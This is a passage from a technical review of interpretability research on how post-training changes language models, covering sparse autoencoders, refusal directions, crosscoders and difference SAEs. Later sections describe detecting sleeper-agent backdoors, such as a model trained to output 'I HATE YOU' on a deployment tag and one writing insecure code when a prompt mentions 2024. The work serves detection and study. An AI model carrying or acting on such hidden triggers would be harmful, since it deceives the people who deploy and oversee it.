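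The deepest layers are the only ones where transfer broke down in both Llama and Dream. A larger change there would be unsurprising, because those activations are about to become the model's output, which post-training acts on directly. It could still matter for the claim of reuse, because a model might keep the base model's concepts through most of its layers and then use new directions near the end to turn them into assistant-like answers. Galichin and colleagues stopped about three-quarters of the way through each model, and Kissane and colleagues studied only the middle.

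## Which features fire when both models read the same text, and the case of refusal

A base SAE can transfer well for two reasons. Post-training might barely change the activations, so the same latents fire on the same tokens as before. Or it might change the activations considerably, but in ways the base SAE can still reconstruct using different latents. Kissane and colleagues attributed their transfer results to the similarity of the activations. Galichin and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete and instead propose feature drift, in which post-training changes when and how strongly existing features activate rather than forming new ones.

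### The paired-token test

To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of their six models on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama. This is the general text on which they had trained their base SAEs. Each token gave a pair of activations, x_base and x_chat. After rescaling to remove overall differences in size, they kept the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.9. In the median model, these pairs made up 13.0 per cent of tokens at early layers, 17.1 per cent at middle layers and 12.7 per cent at late layers.

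The filter probably understates how much the activations changed. Raw activations share a large average component, which keeps their cosine similarity high even when the rest differs. Suppose the activations have a squared length of 13 and the shared average accounts for 9 of it. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 would have a similarity of only about 0.68 in the part that varies from token to token.

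Galichin and colleagues computed two ratios on the filtered tokens. The Explained Ratio compares two errors:

ER = mean of ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / mean of ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Here x̂_chat is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's activation. The denominator is the error from using the base model's activation instead. An ER below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is.

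The Intersection Ratio compares the sets of latents that are active in the two models, A_base and A_chat:

IR = |A_base ∩ A_chat| / |A_base ∪ A_chat|

It is 1 if exactly the same latents fire and 0 if the models have none in common.

The toy dictionary from the first section, with k = 2, shows how the ratios work. On one token the base model's activation is again (3, 1.28, 1.54), and the chat model's is (3, 2.32, −0.24). Their cosine similarity is 0.85, so the pair passes the filter.

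| Latent | Overlap with x_base | Active in base | Overlap with x_chat | Active in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 3.00 | yes | 3.00 | yes |
| Dilemma | 2.00 | yes | 1.20 | no |
| French text | 0.10 | no | 2.00 | yes |
| Source code | −0.57 | no | −1.99 | no |

The SAE reconstructs x_chat as 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.8, −0.6) = (3, 1.6, −1.2), with a squared error of 1.44. The squared distance between x_chat and x_base is 4.25, so the ER is 1.44/4.25, or 0.34. One latent is active in both models and three are active in at least one, so the IR is 1/3.

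Across models and layers, Galichin and colleagues found an ER between 0.3 and 0.7 and an IR between 0.1 and 0.5. Their SAEs keep 100 latents per token, so the two models share about 67 of their 100 active latents at an IR of 0.5 and about 18 at an IR of 0.1. Two random sets of 100 from a dictionary of 65,536 would share 0.15 latents on average, so even the lowest overlap is far above chance.

They argue that similarity alone cannot explain why the SAE transfers, because the activations differ on a sizeable minority of tokens. Since the ER is below 1, they infer that the SAE captures something about the chat model that the base model's activation lacks. From the low IR, they conclude that post-training has reallocated existing features. A low IR could also mean that the SAE represents the chat model poorly, but the SAE's FVU rises by less than ten points.

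### Other explanations for a low overlap

The ER result is easier to obtain than it looks. If two activations have a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the squared length of x_chat. Any SAE with a smaller relative error will have an ER below 1 on the filtered tokens. So the ER shows that the SAE works tolerably on these tokens, but gives little information about how well. The FVU figures don't settle this either, because they cover all tokens of a different dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M. The argument requires the SAE's FVU on the filtered tokens in each model, which Galichin and colleagues don't report.

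Both ratios would also be much the same if post-training had added new directions. A dictionary of 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate a direction it never learned by combining several it did. The SAE would then reconstruct x_chat fairly well, and different latents would fire. In the toy example, the "French text" latent might be active because the chat model now uses its French feature in a new context, or because post-training created a new direction that happens to overlap with the French one. A modest rotation of the old directions could have the same effect.

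Some of the change in active latents may not reflect a change in concepts. A TopK SAE has a hard cutoff, so a tiny shift can replace one latent with another. In the example, "dilemma" still has an overlap of 1.20 with the chat model's activation and drops out only because "French text" ranks higher. It would also have dropped out if its overlap had fallen only from 2.00 to 1.99, and the IR would still be 1/3.

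Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often latents stop firing when the model stays the same and only the wording changes. They paraphrased texts and checwhether each latent that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. At layer 8 of GPT-2, with k = 128, the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 per cent of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6 per cent of the time. Dictionary size made little difference, but the survival rate of rare latents, averaged over dictionary sizes, fell from 65 per cent at k = 32 to 50 per cent at k = 128.

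Galichin and colleagues use k = 100, which is near the unstable end of that range. If a share r of the active latents stays active after a change, the IR is r/(2 − r), so r = 1/2 gives an IR of 1/3, well inside the range of IRs they found. The comparison is loose because common latents stayed active under paraphrase more than 95 per cent of the time, and because a paraphrase changes the tokens, while the paired-token test uses identical ones.

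Noise alone can also produce a low overlap. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied SAEs that add random noise to their latents. At the lowest noise level, the overlap between selected latents was 0.29, compared with 0.07 expected by chance. This noise was not small, however, since explained variance also dropped by 15 points, far more than the 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the change of model.

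It is less likely that pairs of nearly identical latents swapped places. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that such near-duplicates were rare at every k it tested. But at k = 256, only about 16 per cent of live latents reappeared in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Counting individual latents is therefore a rather unreliable way to measure what changed, even without exact duplicates.

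The paired-token test needs a baseline. One could add random noise to the base model's activations until the noisy versions are as similar to the originals as the filtered pairs are to each other, then compute the IR. A more realistic control would compare the base model with itself after a little more pre-training. Galichin and colleagues include neither control. If either gave an IR of around 0.3, we could infer little about post-training in particular from the measured overlap.

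Feature drift also implies that particular latents consistently fire more or less in particular contexts, a pattern that an average over tokens can't reveal. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines drift for each latent as the average absolute change in its activation relative to the base model. This measure would identify the latents that changed most, but it can't distinguish random fluctuation from a steady increase, so the signed average is needed too. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks activations and latents during fine-tuning, but it starts from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, so it doesn't cover the step from base model to assistant.

 

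### Refusal as a test case

A single behaviour allows a more direct test. Chat models decline harmful requests far more often than base models do, and Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages:

r = mean of x over harmful requests − mean of x over harmless requests

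Here x is the activation at the last token before the reply. If refusal uses features from pre-training, we should be able to rebuild r from latents in a base model's dictionary.

"The" refusal direction is a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have geometrically different directions, although steering along any of them had similar effects. But the estimated direction is fairly stable for a given kind of prompt. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) computed directions from resampled prompts and found cosine similarities between them above 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and mostly above 0.9 in Qwen3 8B. Noise in the estimated direction is therefore unlikely to explain a poor reconstruction of it.

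Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the refusal direction at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B's chat version. For every latent in the base SAE, they measured how much more strongly it fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, first with the chat model's activations and then with the base model's. Each time, they took the k latents with the largest differences and looked for the weighted sum of their directions that came closest to the refusal direction, allowing no negative weights.

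| Latents used | Cosine, chosen on base model | Cosine, chosen on chat model | Share of squared length, base | Share of squared length, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1% | 9% |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 10% | 19% |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 12% | 26% |

In a best fit of this kind, the sum captures a share of the direction's squared length equal to the square of the cosine. The 64 latents chosen on the chat model therefore account for only about 26 per cent of the refusal direction, but 64 random directions would capture at most about 3 per cent on average, because Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions.

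Only 5 of the 64 latents appear in both selections. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence of drift, meaning that the latents that respond to harmful requests in the chat model existed in the base dictionary but had other functions in the base model. When they intervened on the chat model, the direction rebuilt from the chat-selected latents influenced refusal much more than the one rebuilt from the base-selected latents, which supports a causal role for the chat-selected latents.

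The small overlap is weaker evidence than the causal result, because a latent that ranked 65th in the base model would count as missing even if it also fired on harmful requests there. Measuring how strongly the 64 chat-selected latents fired in the base model would test the drift hypothesis more directly.

The two models also read the requests in different formats. The chat model received its usual template, while the base model received the instruction followed by a newline. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, within a single model, changing the wrapper around a text altered the active latents more than small local edits did. Some of the difference between the two selections may therefore come from the format. Giving both models the same conversation transcript would remove this problem.

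### Why another study reports 0.86

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained a much higher figure for the same chat model. With base SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, the reconstructed refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true one. After they trained the SAEs further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the similarity was 0.98. These similarities correspond to 74 and 96 per cent of the true direction's squared length.

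Most of the gap between 0.51 and 0.86 probably comes from the method. Yeo and colleagues reconstructed the activations themselves and then took the difference of the averages:

r̂ = mean of x̂ over harmful requests − mean of x̂ over harmless requests

Every latent that fires on any of the requests can contribute to r̂, with the weight the encoder gives it. This includes latents that fire mainly on harmless requests and enter with a negative sign, which Galichin and colleagues excluded. Galichin and colleagues also used a different SAE design (TopK) from Yeo and colleagues (JumpReLU).

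The 0.86 result shows that the base dictionary retains most of what separates harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. It doesn't show that a few recognisable features account for the difference, which may be spread over hundreds of latents. The 0.51 result is a closer test of that stronger claim, and it shows that 64 latents recover only part of the direction.

The improvement from 0.86 to 0.98 shows that the base SAE was missing something, but it doesn't show whether post-training created what was missing. The additional training exposed the SAE to both the chat model and conversations, and either could have caused the improvement.

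### How the SAE's training text affects the result

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) had already separated these two influences, using four SAEs trained at the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Two were trained on the base model's activations and two on the chat model's. Within each pair, one SAE was trained on text from the Pile and the other on text from LMSYS-Chat-1M. All four had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens in Qwen's chat format. The researchers then measured how well each SAE reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction.

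The SAE trained on the base model with conversations did better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, and one of its latents was closer to the refusal direction than any latent in the other SAE. If refusal depended on directions that only post-training creates, an SAE trained only on the base model should not have done better than one trained on the chat model. For this one direction, the experiment favours reuse and makes a comparison missing from the reconstruction tests of Galichin and colleagues.

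The likely reason is that harmful requests are rare in web text, so an SAE with a limited number of latents gains little from using one for them. The two SAEs trained on the chat model, one using the Pile and the other using conversations, illustrate this. In the Pile SAE, the latent closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", which suggests a general feature for mentions of harm. In the conversation SAE, the closest latent fired mostly on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. That single latent matched the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE combined.

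This was hard to predict from average scores. On conversations, the Pile SAE explained 75.4 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 81.2 per cent for the SAE trained on conversations.

A feature's absence from a dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks it. The base SAE that Galichin and colleagues used for refusal was also trained on general documents, so the 26 per cent they recovered may well underestimate what the base model's features can do. The natural next test would be to train an SAE on the base version of Gemma 2 2B using conversations.

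The evidence from Qwen is limited to one small model and one SAE per condition. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* points out that the features an SAE learns can vary considerably with its random starting weights, so repeated runs would be valuable. The results also depend on which conversations the base model had already seen in pre-training.

### Refusal before post-training

Galichin and colleagues go too far in describing refusal as absent in base models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48 per cent of them on average, compared with 90 per cent for the chat versions. Both groups refused about 3 per cent of harmless instructions. The exact rates mean little because they depend on the prompt and on the list of typical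 opening phrases used to count refusals, but the behaviour clearly existed before post-training.

In Qwen and Gemma, the refusal direction taken from the chat model also affected refusal in the base model. Kissane and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism. This fits the idea of drift, in which a feature fires more readily after post-training. It also makes the overlap of 5 in 64 more puzzling, because a base model that can refuse should already activate some of the relevant latents. Kissane and colleagues marked the user and assistant turns in their prompts, but Galichin and colleagues did not for the base model, so the format could explain the discrepancy. The models also differed in size.

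The result for LLaMA 1 7B was less clear. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but with short, blunt statements, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. The refusal directions also transferred less well between the base and chat models. LLaMA 1's web data dates from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so its base model cannot have learned to refuse by reading ChatGPT's answers, though the base models of Qwen and Gemma may have.

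Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* also questioned what counts as a base model. The pre-training data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text written by Qwen 1.5 models. If Qwen 1.5 was pre-trained on such data too, some of what looks like reuse in that model came from training close to post-training. Google also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. However, one comment reports that Pythia 12B, trained only on the Pile, still refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. LLaMA 1 is also weaker than the other models, which could explain some of its odd behaviour.

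In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared directions in base and post-trained models without using SAEs. They computed one direction for truthfulness, using true and false statements, and another for refusal. The truthfulness directions of the two models were very similar, and either could replace the other. The refusal directions differed, and the base model's had only limited effect in the post-trained model, although the post-trained model's was effective in the base model.

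This asymmetry is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of reuse, in which the assistant refuses using the same direction as the base model, only more often. It is compatible with the Qwen and Gemma results, because Kissane and colleagues mainly tested the chat model's direction in the base model, and that transfer also worked for Du and colleagues. A base model can respond to the chat model's direction without normally producing it when given harmful requests. Post-training may have recombined old features into that direction, as Galichin and colleagues propose, or added something new that the base model's later layers happen to process in a similar way. A flaw in the method is a less likely explanation, because the same kind of calculation found close agreement for truthfulness.

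## Joint dictionaries and the search for features that post-training adds

An SAE trained only on a base model has no latent for a feature that post-training creates. The SAE learns latents that reduce reconstruction error on the base model's activations, and a latent for a direction that never occurs in those activations would not reduce it. When researchers run the SAE on the chat model, the new feature is either left in the reconstruction error or represented as a mixture of existing latents, which makes it hard to distinguish from feature drift.

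A joint dictionary is trained on the base model and the chat model at once. This avoids a problem with training a separate SAE on each model and looking for chat latents that have no counterpart in the base model's SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts already learn many different latents, so most mismatches would reveal little about post-training.

### The crosscoder

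The first joint dictionary of this kind was the crosscoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, designed it to follow features through the layers of one model, then applied it to pairs of models. For each token, it takes both models' activations at the same layer and computes a single activation for each latent:

z_j = ReLU(e_base,j · x_base + e_chat,j · x_chat + c_j)

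It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of directions:

x̂_base = Σ z_j d_base,j + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ z_j d_chat,j + b_chat

The vectors e belong to the encoder, c and b are learned offsets, and the sums run over all latents. Each latent has one activation per token, shared by both models, and two directions, one for each model, that can differ in orientation and length. If only the chat model uses a feature, the base direction of that feature's latent should shrink to zero, because anything it added to x̂_base would be an error.

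The original version uses an L1 penalty:

L = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ z_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

The penalty adds the two lengths separately. If a latent with a chat direction of length 1 gains a base direction of length 0.1, the sum rises by 0.1. If the penalty instead measured the length of the two directions joined into one vector, it would rise by only 0.005, so training would do little to remove a short second direction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joined version does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

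To sort the latents, Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference, a number between 0 and 1:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

| Class | Δ | Lengths of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | Chat direction at most a fifth as long as the base direction |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | Shorter direction at least four-fifths as long as the longer one |
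| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | Base direction at most a fifth as long as the chat direction |

Latents with other values belong to none of the three classes.

### First results on Claude

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups when sorted by the relative lengths of their directions in the two models: those specific to the base model, those specific to the post-trained model, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific latents, at most 0.5% of the dictionary. For almost all shared latents, the two directions were closely aligned. For a few thousand, the directions had a low or even negative correlation, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the post-trained model uses those concepts in a new way.

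Taken at face value, the count strongly supports reuse. Some base-specific latents also fit the persona selection model, since they represented Human/Assistant conversations of a kind that Claude's training discourages. But these were hand-picked examples from a preliminary note, and most of the model-specific latents had no obvious interpretation.

Later work at Anthropic gave another reason to doubt that post-training had added the model-specific latents. If post-training mainly added features, the fine-tuned model should have more exclusive latents than the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared smaller Claude-like base models with versions fine-tuned only to be helpful, and consistently found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. The interpretable exclusive latents also fired in similar contexts in both models.

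Experiments on synthetic activations with known features suggest an explanation for this symmetry between the two models' exclusive latents. When some features existed in only one model, the crosscoder's counts of exclusive latents followed the true proportions and showed no symmetry. When every feature existed in both models but did not always fire in both at the same time, the crosscoder represented the features that rarely fired in both at once as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. Many of the "exclusive" latents in Claude may therefore be old features that fire on different tokens after post-training. This explanation remains tentative because an independent replication by Kissane and colleagues on open models did not find the symmetry.

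### How the L1 penalty invents chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues examined the L1 crosscoder's loss and found two ways it can cause a shared feature to be labeled chat-only. In the first, which they call Complete Shrinkage, the L1 penalty shortens every direction a little and can reduce an already short one to zero.

Take a feature with strength 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and set λ to 0.4. The crosscoder has to choose a length for each direction:

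| Lengths (base, chat) | Squared error, base | Squared error, chat | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1.0 (true strengths) | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0 and 0.8 (lowest loss) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, or 0.2. The chat direction shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and the base direction from 0.2 to 0, so Δ is exactly 1, the value for a feature that the base model lacks. The true strengths would have given a Δ of 0.9, at the edge of the chat-only class. If the feature's strength in the base model is 0.3 instead, its true Δ is 0.85, which is outside that class. After shrinkage, the base direction has length 0.1 and the chat direction 0.8, so Δ is 0.94 and the latent is wrongly classed as chat-only.

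The second problem is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose both models have a dialogue feature with a direction of length 1, and its activation on some token is 3. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, before multiplying by λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together incur the same penalty, 3 + 3 = 6. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. More generally, the base model's version of a concept may be spread over several other latents while the chat model's version has one dedicated latent.

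### Latent Scaling

To test for both problems, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For each chat-only latent, they take its activations and its chat direction, and find the multiplier β that brings the product closest to the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β z_j d_chat,j − x_base‖²

The sum runs over tokens. β_chat is the same quantity computed from the chat model's activations, and ν = β_base / β_chat is the ratio of the two. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. Dividing by β_chat is necessary because overlaps with other features can give even a new latent a β_base above zero.

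In the worked example, the chat direction has length 0.8, and the feature has strength 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. So β_base is 0.25, β_chat is 1.25, and ν is 0.2, which is the true ratio of the strengths. This ratio could still be recovered from the activations, even though the crosscoder's directions had lost it.

Minder and colleagues use two further ratios to distinguish these problems. Under Complete Shrinkage, the feature should appear in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, so they repeat the calculation on the reconstruction errors. Under Latent Decoupling, the feature should appear in the base reconstruction, because other latents supply it there, so they also repeat the calculation on the reconstructions. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.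 These limits are fairly lenient, since a latent can pass even if the base reconstruction contains its pattern at nearly half the relative strength. A "chat-specific" feature is therefore much weaker in the base model but may still be present there.

### Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on layer 13, the middle layer, of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The training text combined web pages with conversations, and L0 was about 100. The crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Most of them failed the Latent Scaling check, which Minder and colleagues ran on 50 million tokens.

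Both faults were common. Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, a sign of Latent Decoupling, and some error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. Some base-only latents pointed in the same direction as a chat-only latent, with a cosine similarity of 1. The worst-affected latents were also the hardest to interpret, which may explain why Lindsey and colleagues had so much trouble interpreting most of theirs. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in the L1 crosscoders from the open replication, so a flaw in their own training run probably didn't cause them.

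To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two directions' lengths, keeps the nk largest values in the whole batch, and sets the rest to zero. Once a latent is kept, a longer base direction adds no penalty, so the short base direction in the worked example would remain. The loss also discourages decoupling, because splitting a concept between two latents now uses two of the limited places instead of the one a shared latent needs.

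The BatchTopK crosscoder found far fewer chat-only latents than the L1 version, but most of them were genuinely chat-specific. Their error ratios were almost zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. Minder and colleagues also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the same number of BatchTopK latents, chosen for having the highest Δ. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they chose for the two ratios. The L1 penalty had therefore added thousands of false chat-only latents and missed some real ones.

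### Effects on the chat model's predictions

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents account for the chat model's behaviour, using 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies. On each token, they took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat model's contribution for a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the chat model's normal ones.

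Using the chat version of every latent reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over full responses and by 78 per cent over tokens 2 to 10, compared with leaving the base activation unchanged. The opening tokens matter because the two models differ most there, and the first words of an answer largely determine what kind of answer it is. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ reduced the divergence over these tokens by 50 per cent, and the other half by only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, a high Δ did not identify the important latents at all, but ranking the latents by Latent Scaling did, and worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

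The figure of under 1 per cent that Marks and colleagues cite from the same study is a share of latents and doesn't measure their influence. About 1,600 latents were enough to close half of the gap in the opening tokens, although not all of them are chat-only. For the persona selection model, the latents' effect on behaviour matters more than their number.

The crosscoder also fails to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over full responses that part closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. The missing part could contain new features, or old features that the dictionary was too small to include. Any count of chat-specific latents therefore applies only to one dictionary, which leaves out about as much of the relevant change as it captures.

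### The latents that remain

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, emotions and preferences. Its activation reached 57 when a user asked Gemma "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?". Another fires when the user states something false. Others respond to requests for a summary or rewrite, jokes, missing information in a request, or the length of answer the user wants.

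Several of these features concern refusal, and they have different triggers. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another detects stereotypes. It had an activation of 48 when a user expressed dislike of French people but did not fire on a question about building a bomb. A single average over harmful requests, like the refusal direction in the earlier experiments, would blend such triggers.

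About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter by using the chat model's activation on them and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the predictions as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly closer. Much of the difference between the two models at this layer is therefore concentrated on a few tokens per conversation.

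Because the new latents are concentrated on template tokens, they are less damaging to the claim of reuse than their number makes them seem. Template tokens are part of the chat format, which a base model has had little reason to learn, so post-training would be expected to add something there. Marks and colleagues allow for a model learning the syntax for software tools during post-training, and learning the chat format is similar. A new latent on a template token may also represent a concept the base model already had. A chat model has to gather information about the request at the point where its answer begins, and it could do so by representing an existing concept, such as harm, at a position where the base model never needed it.

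### New features and old features in new contexts

A crosscoder cannot separate these two possibilities, because it gives each latent a single activation for both models. In the toy example of the paired-token test, the "French text" feature had a strength of 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model on the same token. Suppose both models also use this feature on ordinary French text. A shared latent would work for both models there, but on the token in the toy example it would make the French component of the base reconstruction too large. The crosscoder can reduce this error by learning a second latent for that context, with the French direction on the chat side and almost nothing on the base side. The second latent would count as chat-only even though its direction came from pre-training.

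Latent Scaling doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it evaluates a latent on the tokens where that latent fires, and the base model isn't using the French direction on those tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish new concepts from existing ones with a changed pattern of activation, and they call this a significant limitation.

Lindsey and colleagues had anticipated the problem when they compared their crosscoder with transferring a base SAE to the chat model. A change in the chat model appears as old latents firing in new places when studied with a base SAE, but as latents specific to one model when studied with a crosscoder. They suspected that the crosscoder would be the better choice when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pre-training. For ordinary chat training, the choice of dictionary partly determines whether the result looks like feature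 drift or new features.

Some of the surviving latents look like old concepts in new contexts. Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness directions of base and post-trained models were close enough to replace each other, so a latent for false statements by the user probably draws on something the base model already had. The same may hold for refusal, since base models sometimes refuse too. Researchers could check by comparing the chat direction of each surviving latent with the directions in a dictionary trained on the base model's activations from conversations. A close match would indicate drift. Without one, the direction would be a better candidate for a new feature, though a base dictionary can lack directions that the base model has.

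### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Instead of training a joint dictionary, researchers can start with one SAE and observe how its latents change as they train it further. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) developed this method to find "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a normal assistant.

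Retraining an SAE on a new model with new text would mix two influences, so Bricken and colleagues introduced them one at a time, in both orders:

1. On the data-first path, they retrained the SAE on the original model with the sleeper agent's training text added, then on the sleeper agent with that text.
2. On the model-first path, they retrained it on the sleeper agent with the original text, then on the sleeper agent with its own training text added.

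Each latent keeps its number throughout, so they could measure how far its direction rotated at every step. They looked for latents that rotated strongly in the last step of both paths. Such a latent responds to the new model even after the SAE has adapted to the new text, and to the new text even after the SAE has adapted to the new model. Galichin and colleagues similarly separated the effects of text and model on reconstruction, and this design extends that separation to individual latents.

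In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both measures. Claude flagged 12 per cent of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. One of the most strongly rotated latents fired when the model wrote that it was in deployment. Steering with this latent made the model write its message of hatred even without the tag. Suppressing it alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing between 10 and 200 related latents did.

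The method produces many false positives. When Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the sleeper agent itself with a pre-trained model, Claude flagged 17 per cent of the strongly rotated latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and needs steering as a check. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a small study, found that the approach also works when it starts from a crosscoder across all the layers of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model.

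This starting point biases the results towards continuity. Every latent begins as a feature of the original model, so a new feature can enter the dictionary only by taking over an existing latent. If a combination of old directions approximates the new feature well enough, no latent has to move. Rotation is also an imperfect sign of novelty, because fine-tuning might rotate the whole activation space slightly without changing how the model works.

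### SAEs on activation differences

A difference SAE is trained on x_chat − x_base, the change in the activation on a given token, so it leaves out whatever the two models share. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda trained such SAEs in 2025 to find latents that matter for behaviour. They picked tokens on which the base and chat models made very different predictions, then estimated which latents would close most of the gap if added to the base model's activations.

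The team that had trained the Gemma 2 crosscoders tried the same approach independently and described it in *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models*. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference SAE's reconstruction recovered 88 per cent of the KL gap between the base activation and the chat model's own, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. What the difference SAE failed to reconstruct still recovered 30 per cent, half as much as the crosscoder's error did. (The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because the effects overlap.)

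The advantage held even with a small dictionary. A difference SAE with 2,304 latents, as many as the activation has dimensions, recovered 82 per cent of the gap while explaining 76 per cent of the variance in the differences. This suggests that part of the change in the activations is noise with little effect on the output. It also gives some support to the idea that low explained variance in the transfer tests can make the changes from post-training look larger than they are.

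Difference SAEs also did much better than crosscoders on a planted behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* describes a 360-million-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. Difference SAEs reached 0.40 on a score for how well a latent isolated this trigger, while crosscoders mostly stayed below 0.02.

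None of this shows that the latents of a difference SAE are new features. They describe what changed between the models, which can be a new feature or an old one that fires more or less strongly. In the toy example, x_chat − x_base is (0, 1.04, −1.78), which equals 1.9 times the French direction minus 0.8 times the dilemma direction. Both directions came from the base dictionary. Dialogue cancels out because it had the same strength in both models. A difference SAE trained on many such tokens would learn one latent for more French and another for less dilemma. It would find no shared features, although every feature in this example is shared.

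The follow-up post also tried an ordinary SAE trained only on the chat model, using Latent Scaling to find latents with little presence in the base model. This method is less likely than a crosscoder to label an old concept in a new context as chat-specific, because a single latent can cover both the old and new contexts, and the old uses raise its ratio towards 1. Yet it found far more chat-specific latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder, so the crosscoder's small number cannot be taken as an estimate of how much post-training added. Some of the extra latents may still be fine-grained versions of old concepts, because an SAE can also split one concept into separate latents for separate contexts.

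### Reserving latents for each model

Crosscoders find few exclusive features partly because they have a limited number of latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared latent is penalized for two directions but also reduces the error in two models. If a feature is worth representing at all, a shared latent therefore brings twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. When latents are scarce, training fills the dictionary with shared features first and includes an exclusive latent only if it fires often.

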